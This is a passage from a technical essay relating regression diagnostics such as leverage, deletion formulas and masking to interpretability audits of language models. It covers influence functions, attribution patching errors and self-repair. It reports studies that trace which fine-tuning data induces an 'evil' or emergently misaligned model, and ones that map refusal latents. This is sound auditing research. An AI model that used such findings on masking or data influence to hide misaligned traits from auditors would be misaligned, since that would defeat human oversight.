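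Hooker and Mentch (2019) make a strong case for refitting in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They object to methods that shuffle one variable and run the result through the old model. If a model contains both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. They simulated data with ten variables and known coefficients, where two of the variables had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and small neural networks, shuffling ranked those two above other variables with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. With linear models, the order was correct. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the variable and training again, or shuffling it only in ways that preserve its relation to the other variables.

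An auditor has a reason not to follow that advice. Gao and colleagues note that leaving the model fixed is best suited to finding how much a variable affects the model, while refitting shows how much the variable matters for predicting the outcome. The auditor is asking about the model as deployed, so ablation without refitting is the right operation. If a network has two latents that could each support deception and relies on one of them, learning that it could have relied on the other after retraining is of little use. The worry about pregnant men remains, however, since setting one latent to its average while the latents that usually accompany it stay high may produce activations that never occur in use.

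The effect of deleting a row from a regression includes the effect of refitting the model. Each observation has a weight of 1 in the sum that the fit minimises, and deletion reduces that weight to 0. The influence function multiplies the fit's rate of change at the current weight by the change in weight. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes components in a similar way, giving each a setting t, where 0 leaves its activation alone and 1 replaces it completely. The exact effect is the change in the output between t = 0 and t = 1, and the attribution score is the derivative at t = 0.

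Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the row version to modern machine learning. Let θ be the model's weights, z one of n training examples and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to θ. The influence of z on the loss at a test point is

I(z, test) = −∇L(test)′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. Removing z changes its weight in the average by −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for refitting, because it reflects how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. Koh and Liang showed its importance with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, but many of those images turned out to be harmful when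 they included it.

For least squares, the same slope-times-step calculation predicts that deleting observation i changes the coefficients by −(X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ. This is the exact deletion formula without its leverage correction, the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). In the eleven-point dataset, the predicted change for an ordinary point is 0.0165 in size and the true change is 0.0167. For the outlier, whose leverage is 0.909, the predicted change is 0.165 but the true change is 1.82.

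The theory behind the general formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of removing an image and retraining. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, so evidence that the formula works for them has to come from retraining experiments.

The two scores have opposite sign conventions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) restates the usual convention for influence, in which a positive value means that giving an example more weight raises the test loss. Removing that example should therefore lower the loss, whereas removing a component with a positive attribution score should raise it.

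### Concept Influence

If an auditor has found a direction that seems to stand for malice, a natural follow-up is to ask which training examples strengthened it. Ordinary influence functions trace the loss on a particular reply, and they tend to pick out examples that share words with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with the projection onto a concept direction. If v is the direction and f(x) = v·a(x) is the projection on a test input x, the score of a training example z is

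I(z, v) = ∇f(x)′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Rows receive the scores, and the target is a direction inside the model. The nearest classical measure is DFBETA, which measures how a row affects one coefficient instead of the whole fit. The published formula omits a minus sign. Fitting moves the weights down the loss gradient, so giving z more weight changes the projection by the negative of the formula's value.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining, the test a statistician would ask for. They used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture and ranked every example by its score for an "evil" direction. They then removed the examples at one end of the ranking, fine-tuned again and had a language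 model grade the replies for evil from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 1% after training on the full dataset and around 10% after training on the selected subset, according to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*. Concept Influence did not always beat methods that need less compute. When the trait was sycophancy, an approximation called Projection Difference did best on the opinions and medical datasets.

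The approximations simplify the formula in stages. Replacing H with the identity matrix removes the adjustment for the other training examples. A second replacement removes the matrix linking the training input to the test input, which leaves v·∇L(z), with the gradient now taken with respect to the activations. Kowal and colleagues treat this as roughly proportional to the difference, along v, between the activations for the training reply and those for the model's own reply to the same prompt. That difference is Projection Difference, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Leaving out the model's own reply gives the simplest version, Vector Filter, which is the projection of the training example onto v.

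| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | What remains of deletion with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s | Estimated through H⁻¹ |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | Estimated through H⁻¹ |
| Projection Difference | 142 s | None; compares two replies along v |
| Vector Filter | 57 s | None; projects one reply onto v |

The 20-fold speed-up applies only to Vector Filter. Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, and the times for both exclude preparing H⁻¹. Vector Filter is faster, but it doesn't estimate the effect of deleting a training example. An example can project strongly onto the evil direction and still change nothing if the model would have given that reply anyway. On the mathematics dataset, where the errors look nothing like malice, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

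Vector Filter did very well on more ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all of the English data raised a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised instruction-following to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. The full influence calculation brought no benefit here, probably because the examples to avoid were obviously bad and a projection was enough to detect them.

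Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions also differ more than their shared formula might suggest, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four misalignment datasets and a weaker one on the fourth, medical advice. Both methods estimate the effect of reweighting an example, but on different quantities.

### A ridge regression on SAE latents

As with a least-squares probe, the classical formulas hold exactly if the auditor fits a regression to a network's latents. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the model's tenth layer and kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Each row of their table is an evaluation prompt, each column is one of the 75 latents, and the outcome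 is the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't". They fitted a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

W = U⁻¹X′Y, with U = X′X + λI

W holds the 75 coefficients, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network's decision.

Every prompt in this table has a leverage, hᵢ = xᵢ′U⁻¹xᵢ. Deleting the prompt and refitting changes the coefficients by exactly −U⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), provided λ stays the same. An auditor could therefore check whether a few unusual prompts account for a coefficient before interpreting it. The auditor could also drop a latent and refit, which would take a lot of compute with the network itself.

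Habibi and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to know how each of 200 fine-tuning pairs, 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones, would change the coefficients. These pairs are not rows of the table. To score a pair, the researchers take one small training step on it, measure the changes ΔX in the latents and ΔY in the refusal log-probabilities over all the evaluation prompts, and calculate how the regression would respond. Their first-order formula rearranges to

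ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔX′r + X′(ΔY − ΔX W))

where r is the column of residuals. The second term contains the part of the change in refusal that the old coefficients do not already explain. Take a table with one latent and two prompts, where the activations are 1 and 2, the outcomes are 1 and 3, and λ is 1. The coefficient is 7/6 = 1.167. If a training step raises the second activation to 2.1 and leaves the outcomes alone, the formula gives a change of −0.028, and a fresh fit gives the same to three decimal places. The coefficient falls because the latent is now more active without any more refusal to show for it.

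A single pair can have wide effects. For example, training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog moved the coefficient of a latent for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope. It also moved the coefficient of a latent for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and the coefficient of a latent for copyright permissions towards compliance.

The mathematics is exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate only roughly approximates the network. On held-out prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3% accuracy on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. It reached 63.9% against 50% on a balanced set, and 69.6% against 68.0% on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The coefficients can also mislead. In five of six fits, the latent with the largest positive coefficient was associated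 with fewer refusals when taken alone. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the regression using that latent to offset the other coefficients.

Habibi and colleagues also tried using the scores to clean up the training data. After fine-tuning on all 200 pairs, the model refused 97% of harmful prompts but also many harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 79.5%, down from 85% before fine-tuning. Removing 86 pairs with an automatic rule raised accuracy to 80%. When two of the researchers instead reviewed 48 suspicious refusals and removed 34, accuracy rose to 84%. The test had 200 prompts, so the increase from 79.5% to 84% was nine more correct answers. The manual removals left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, and that imbalance could have made the model refuse less often regardless of which refusals were removed. The researchers say that a comparison with random removals is still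 needed.

### Identities and analogies

In the table below, an identity is a parallel in which the same formula holds exactly under the stated condition.

| In regression | In a network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a variable to its mean in a fixed model | Attribution score with a mean reference | Identity if the output is linear in the component; otherwise a first-order estimate |
| Deleting a variable and refitting | Ablating a component | Analogy; ablation does not refit |
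| Slightly reweighting an observation and refitting | Influence function of a training example | Identity for least squares; analogy for deep networks |
| Effect of an observation on one coefficient (DFBETA) | Concept Influence | Analogy, supported by retraining experiments |
| Leverage and exact deletion formulas | Evaluation prompts in Habibi and colleagues' ridge regression | Identity for the surrogate with λ fixed; no guarantee for the network |
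| High leverage with a zero residual | High activation with a zero gradient | Analogy, untested |

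## When a gradient misjudges a removal

Influence functions and attribution scores are accurate only if the rate of change they start from stays roughly constant throughout the removal. Least squares is useful for seeing how large the error can get, because it has an exact formula for every stage between keeping an observation and deleting it.

### Reducing one observation's weight

Suppose the analyst gives observation i a weight of 1 − u in the sum of squares and leaves every other weight at 1. At u = 0 nothing has changed, and at u = 1 the observation has gone. For a line through the origin, with S = Σxₖ² and b(u) for the new slope, the derivation of the deletion formula still works if u·xᵢ² replaces xᵢ²:

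b − b(u) = u·xᵢrᵢ / (S − u·xᵢ²) = (xᵢrᵢ/S) × u/(1 − u·hᵢ)

When u is tiny, the slope changes at a rate of xᵢrᵢ/S, which is the derivative score. The exact change at u = 1 is xᵢrᵢ/(S(1 − hᵢ)). Therefore

exact effect of deletion = derivative score / (1 − hᵢ)

With several variables, the factor is the same for every coefficient. The derivative has the right sign but understates the effect unless the leverage or the effect is zero. The true effect is 1.1 times the score at a leverage of 0.1, twice the score at 0.5, and 100 times the score at 0.99.

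The outlier at (10, 10) in the eleven-point dataset has a leverage of 0.909, which makes the factor 11.

| Weight left on the outlier | Slope | Actual change | Change predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.765 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.152 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.390 | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.149 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.818 | 0.165 |

More than half of the change comes from the last tenth of the weight. The outlier contributes 100 to the sum of squared x-values and the other ten points contribute 10 in total, so even at a tenth of its weight the outlier contributes as much as the rest combined.

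The derivative score has the same weakness as the ordinary residual because it contains that residual (1.82), while the exact effect contains the deleted residual (20).

Because the factor differs between observations, it can also distort a ranking. In the drug trial, the misrecorded patient on 10 milligrams and the correctly recorded patient on 1 milligram both have derivative scores for the slope that are 0.086 in size. But deleting the first patient changes the slope by 1.08, while deleting the second changes it by only 0.14.

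### A single extreme outlier

Understating an effect would matter less if the outlier still ranked first. It does among the eleven points, where its score is ten times any other, but Huang and colleagues showed that this is not guaranteed. Using their dataset of 1,000 ordinary points and one at (10⁶, 10⁶), they tested whether several methods could find the point whose removal changes the slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. Ranking by derivative score selected an ordinary point and predicted no reversal. Refitting without that point also left the sign unchanged, so an analyst who checked the result this way would still have missed the problem. Ranking by the exact deletion formula found the outlier.

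The derivative score fails here because it equals the true change multiplied by 1 − h, which is about 10⁻⁹ for the outlier. A true change of 2 therefore becomes a score of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. An ordinary point's score is about 10⁻⁹ times its residual, and the residuals have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so nearly a fifth of the ordinary points score higher than the outlier in the direction that lowers the slope.

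Huang and colleagues also proved a limit result for regressions without an intercept. They hold all the points but one fixed and move that one ever further from the origin in a straight line, increasing its outcome in proportion. Its derivative score tends to zero because both its factors, the residual and the leverage-like term (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ, tend to zero. The scores of the other points tend to limits that need not be zero.

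Their example has two explanatory variables and three points, at (λ, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 6), with outcomes λ, 2 and 3. As λ grows, the second coefficient approaches −0.31. The score for that coefficient tends to 0 for the outlier at (λ, 0) and to 0.018 for the point at (3, 4). Refitting gives the opposite order, because removing the point at (3, 4) changes the coefficient by 0.026, while removing the outlier changes it by 0.81, to 0.50.

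The result applies less to models with a single coefficient, where all the scores approach zero together. If the outlier among the eleven points moves to (100, 100), its score is only 0.002, while the true change is 2.00, but its score is still ten times that of any other point.

### Models with many parameters

Even without outliers, leverage can be high when a regression has many coefficients relative to its observations, because the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations (p/n). With 5 coefficients and 10,000 observations, the derivative captures almost all of the true effect of removing nearly any point. With half as many coefficients as observations, the average leverage is 0.5, and the derivative typically captures about half of the true effect.

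Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the factor to logistic regression. They divide each influence function by 1 − hᵢ, using a generalised leverage:

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) × xᵢ′H⁻¹xᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the total loss. The division has the same effect as recalculating the Hessian without example i and taking one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. One step is exact for least squares, where the loss is quadratic, but approximate for logistic regression, where the curvature also changes as the coefficients move.

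They tested this on classifiers for images, emails and sounds. The sound classifier had 512 features and 1,600 examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitted the classifiers. Ordinary influence functions usually understated the effect, while the rescaled ones came close to the actual effect in nearly every case. In another test, they added mislabelled pictures to the training data, such as an automobile labelled as a truck. The ordinary scores tended to understate the effect of removing these pictures, which are the kind of examples an auditor would want to find.

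Rubinstein and Hopkins also explain why researchers have found influence functions useful for ranking despite the underestimates. If all examples have similar leverage, their scores are too small by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In their cat-and-dog dataset, the leverages differed enough to change the ranking too. Strong regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, reduces leverage and brings the two scores closer together.

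This matters for audits that use linear probes, which may have thousands of activations as features but only about a thousand labelled sentences. An auditor who asks which sentences determined a probe's direction should use the deletion formula, or the rescaled version for a logistic probe.

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, analyses the effect of deleting a training example as the dataset grows. The effect approaches a function of that example alone if the number of parameters stays fixed, but depends on all the other training examples as well if the number of parameters grows with the dataset. Cui derived the distribution of these effects for a family of regularised linear models with idealised Gaussian data. For classification, examples near the decision boundary had the most influence on average.

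Researchers disagree about what influence functions estimate in deep networks. In 2021 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues called them fragile because their estimates often agreed poorly with retraining, and the agreement depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that retraining from scratch is the wrong comparison. They said influence functions approximate the result of continuing to train from the current weights without the example, with a penalty that keeps the weights and predictions close to where they started. Rubinstein and Hopkins have since shown, but only in logistic regression, that leverage can account for much of the underestimation. Retraining experiments by Kowal and colleagues suggest that the scores can identify groups of examples worth removing from a language model's fine-tuning data, which is easier than predicting each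 effect accurately.

### Saturation in networks

The factor 1/(1 − h) does not apply to ablation, but the gradient can still misestimate its effect because the network's response may curve between the current activation and the reference.

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) shows this, because it rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a component feeds a value of 4 into a sigmoid, which outputs 0.98. Ablating the component to zero lowers the output to 0.50, a fall of 0.48. The gradient at 4 is only 0.018, so the predicted fall is 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. At an input of 10, the predicted fall is only 0.0005, while the true fall is 0.50. A strongly active component can therefore have a large effect and a score near zero, as the extreme outlier does, though for a different reason.

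Unlike the derivative in least squares, a gradient can also overstate an effect. If the input starts at 0 and a researcher patches in a value of 4, the gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted rise is 1.0, about twice the true rise of 0.48.

Researchers soon found both errors in language models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores fit the measured effects of patching weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so measured effects rose only about half as fast as the scores. When they moved the activations gradually from one value to the other, the response flattened out, and a straight line based on the starting gradient overshot it. Even so, choosing connections by these scores recovered known circuits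 better, averaged over three tasks, than a slower method based on actual patching.

Kramár and colleagues found the opposite error in attention heads. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When a single key varies, softmax behaves like a sigmoid, so the gradient is close to zero if the head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Patching a key or query could still redirect the head completely. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, many keys and queries with large true effects ranked low by attribution score.

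Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two forward passes and removed many of the false negatives. They also addressed cases where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel out, a problem closer to masking.

### A second-order correction

*When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a more general treatment, published in June 2026. Let M be the output being measured, δ the change that patching makes to an activation, g the gradient of M and H its Hessian, with both derivatives taken with respect to the activation. The true effect is then

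M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½δ′Hδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution score, and the other two make up its error. The term with H is the curvature of the output in the direction of the patch. It grows with the square of the patch's size, and the remainder grows roughly with the cube, so for small patches the curvature accounts for most of the error.

The reliability score compares the curvature term with the attribution score:

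R = |½δ′Hδ| / |g·δ|

A reliability score near 0 suggests that the attribution estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In the sigmoid example with an input of 4, the curvature term is −0.136 and the attribution estimate is −0.071. The reliability score is therefore 1.9, which would give an auditor reason to distrust the estimate before ablating anything.

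The Hessian for a 4,096-number activation has nearly 17 million entries, but the calculation needs only its product with δ. One backward pass gives the gradient g. A second pass differentiates the scalar g·δ to give the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and taking its dot product with δ completes the term. The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

The corrected estimate adds the curvature term to the attribution score. For the sigmoid, this raises the predicted fall from 0.07 to 0.21, still less than half the true fall of 0.482. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Two steps give 0.439 and four give 0.479. In theory, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

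The table shows results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In the years task it chooses a later year, and in the facts task it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
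|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction cuts the error by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B on the names task. On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The results are most discouraging on the facts task, where most of the error remains and more steps may not help much. On the smaller models, averaging the gradient over ten points along the path leaves errors about as large as the five-step correction does.

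One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, 0.77. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, and the one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

The reliability score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those flagged were that inaccurate. If the researcher merely corrects the flagged scores, false alarms use some extra computation but do no other harm. On GPT-2's names task, correcting only the components above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with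 28% of the computation.

A simpler correction, based on the curvature of the component's own activation function, doesn't work. Across three models, the curvature of the output was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%. A change in one neuron passes through all the later layers, and most of the error comes from how those layers respond. The sigmoid example is unusual because nothing follows the sigmoid.

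The error also depends on the type of component. On Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons scored before their activation function and 4% for neurons scored after it. For SAE latents at two layers of GPT-2, attribution scores already had a correlation above 0.999 with the measured effects, and the correction reduced the small remaining error by 82% and 86%. This is reassuring for audits based on latents, but the test used a small model and a simple task. Nobody has yet shown the same accuracy for latents behind a harmful behaviour in a large model.

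An October 2026 follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses real patches instead of curvature. On a single prompt, many components have errors of the same sign. The method patches a small representative sample of components, shifts all the unmeasured scores by the sample's median error, and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest scores. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest scores. It also had a lower error than the curvature corrections at the settings tested.

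The sample has to be representative, because using the errors of the highest-scoring components to adjust the scores of the rest made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections can be learned from earlier prompts. These corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the names task with one of the two models.

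### The reliability score and leverage

In least squares, the reliability score for deleting an observation is exactly its leverage. With d for the derivative score, the change after removing a fraction u of the weight is

d × u/(1 − hu) = d(u + hu² + h²u³ + …)

and the second term divided by the first, at u = 1, is h. A high value of either quantity is therefore a warning that the starting rate of change will not hold.

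Leverage also gives the full correction, because the series sums to 1/(1 − h). For the outlier among the eleven points, adding only the second-order term would raise the estimate from 0.165 to 0.316, still far below 1.818. In a network, the remaining terms follow no such pattern, so a researcher has to take more steps or run the ablation.

The gradient can also be wrong when the reliability score is zero. A sigmoid has zero curvature at an input of 0, so its reliability score there is zero, yet the gradient overstates the effect of moving the input to 4 by a factor of two. An observation with zero leverage never causes such an error. Leverage also depends only on the explanatory variables, while the reliability score changes with the prompt, the reference and the output being measured. The score considers one component at a time, so it omits the cross-terms that arise when several change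 together.

Leverage reflects how the model refits after a deletion, while the reliability score reflects how a fixed model curves. In a completely linear network, every component would have a reliability score of zero, but even in a linear regression, the derivative understates the effect of deleting an influential observation.

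## Masking: harmful items that hide one another

The outlier at (10, 10) was hard to detect from its residual or its derivative score, but deleting it and refitting exposed it. Deletion also fails if a second bad record lies beside the first, because the remaining one keeps the fitted line where it was. Statisticians call this masking. Huang and colleagues trace warnings about it to Hampel's 1974 paper and the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch.

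Let Δ(A) be the change in a result from removing item A, and Δ(A | B) the change from removing A after B has already been removed. B masks A if Δ(A) is small and Δ(A | B) is large. Removing both changes the result by Δ(B) + Δ(A | B), which can be far larger than Δ(A) + Δ(B).

Enough computation eliminates gradient error, but masking persists even when the analyst computes the exact effect of removing each item on its own, because B is still present when the item it hides is removed.

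### Two outliers in the same place

Suppose we add a second, identical outlier at (10, 10) to the eleven-point dataset. The slope becomes 190/210 = 0.905. Deleting one of the two outliers returns it to 0.818, a change of 0.087. Deleting both gives −1, a change of 1.905, which is eleven times the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

| Outliers at (10, 10) | Slope | Leverage of each | Studentized residual of each | Cook's distance of each | Change from deleting one | Change from deleting all |
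|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 3.16 | 100 | 1.818 | 1.818 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.476 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.087 | 1.905 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.323 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 1.935 |

Each twin has a smaller studentized residual than the ordinary points' 1.03, so the two bad records appear to fit better than the good ones. Each twin's Cook's distance is 0.45, below the common threshold of 1. The stricter 4/n rule of thumb, which gives a threshold of 0.33 here, would still flag them, but adding a third copy of the outlier brings the distance below both thresholds.

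Correcting the gradient does not reveal the reversal, even though it gives the exact effect of deleting one twin. The derivative score predicts that this deletion will change the slope by 0.045. Dividing by the leverage correction, 1 − 0.476, gives the true change of 0.087.

The missing information is in the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix, which the single-deletion formulas do not use. Let two points have residuals r₁ and r₂ and leverages h₁ and h₂, and let h₁₂ be the weight of one point's outcome in the other's fitted value. If the analyst deletes both, the gap between point 1 and the new line is

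((1 − h₂)r₁ + h₁₂r₂) / ((1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) − h₁₂²)

For the twins, h₁, h₂ and h₁₂ are all 0.476 and both residuals are 0.952. The numerator is 0.952 and the denominator is 0.0476, so the gap is 20, the same as for the lone outlier. If h₁₂ were zero, the formula would reduce to the ordinary deleted residual, and the effects of the two separate deletions on the slope would add up exactly to the effect of deleting both points.

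Huang and colleagues proved a general result for a line fitted through the origin. The data contain one point at (λ, λ), another at (λ, λ + c), and any other points that do not all lie at x = 0. As λ grows, the exact effects of deleting each of the first two points separately have a sum that approaches zero, because either point alone holds the slope near 1. The effect of deleting both approaches 1 minus the slope of the remaining points. In the twin example, the joint effect tends to 2. At λ = 100 it is 1.999, while the two separate effects total 0.002.

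The twins still rank first by single deletion, so an analyst who deleted the top two together would discover the reversal. With larger clusters, the ranking itself can be misleading. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and a cluster of ten at about (25, 15). The fitted slope is 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. They then selected the ten points whose individual deletions, computed exactly, lowered the slope most. These were a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and the slope stayed positive after refitting without them.

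The selection went wrong because a cluster point on or below the fitted line has little effect by itself, or an effect in the wrong direction, so ordinary points can outrank it. By a rough calculation, leaving just one of the ten cluster points in the data would keep the slope positive, at about 0.14.

### A network with a spare component

Redundant components can produce the same pattern without any refitting. Suppose a harmful output equals min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two components and both are 1. The sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. A small change in either activation doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either component to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Ablating both reduces it to 0.

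The corrections for curvature cannot help here. As a falls from 1 to 0 in small steps, the gradient stays at zero, so the corrected estimate is also zero, which is correct for a single ablation. The saturated attention heads in Pythia-12B differed because patching one key could have a large effect that the gradient missed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this kind of redundancy can make a whole class of scores fail. If a third component, c, also has an activation of 1 but connects to nothing, then b and c have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Any score calculated from those three quantities must rate b and c equally, even though only b can sustain the harmful output. The difference appears only after the researcher removes a.

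Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate because either input is enough. A search that removes components one by one, keeping only those the network needs, would discard a, find that b is now essential, and report only b. A gradient taken in the intact network misses both.

Restoring components works better. If the researcher starts with both at zero and switches on either a or b alone, the output rises from 0 to 1. But restoration fails with an AND gate such as min(a, b), where switching on one input leaves the output at 0. Chen and colleagues therefore combine removal and restoration.

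Trained networks can be just as redundant. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small networks to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Some components had large gradients with respect to their weights but seemed dispensable. Over ten training runs, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one run, removing them one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, but removing them together cut it from 73% to zero.

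Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict. This overstates the interaction because it divides the joint drop by the average single drop instead of by the sum of the single drops. Ye also concludes that gradients overestimate these components' effects, but the joint result suggests that single ablations underestimate them.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the best-known case of masking in a language model by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in the names task. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The researchers ablated all three and expected the model to fail, but its preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called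 the eight strongest of them "backup name movers". They suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. On factual prompts, they compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with the effect of ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation reduced the score by less than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, though the compensation was only partial on average.

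Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this discrepancy into a measure for single heads. It uses the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up for three fifths of the loss.

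Rushing and Nanda applied the measure to a million tokens of ordinary training text in Pythia-1B, and to other models on smaller or similar samples. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens the network more than made up for the loss of the head.

Part of the repair occurs because a language model rescales its final activations to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head tends to reduce their overall size, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of the repair to this step.

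Another part comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is generally due to this kind of opposition, which is already present in the intact model.

### Tests in newer and larger models

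Masking also occurs inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. Their attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Because attention weights must add up to 1, suppressing the first token moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Suppressing both of the first two tokens moves the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0.

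The gradient has the same blind spot. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and let gⱼ be the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score behind the weight is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

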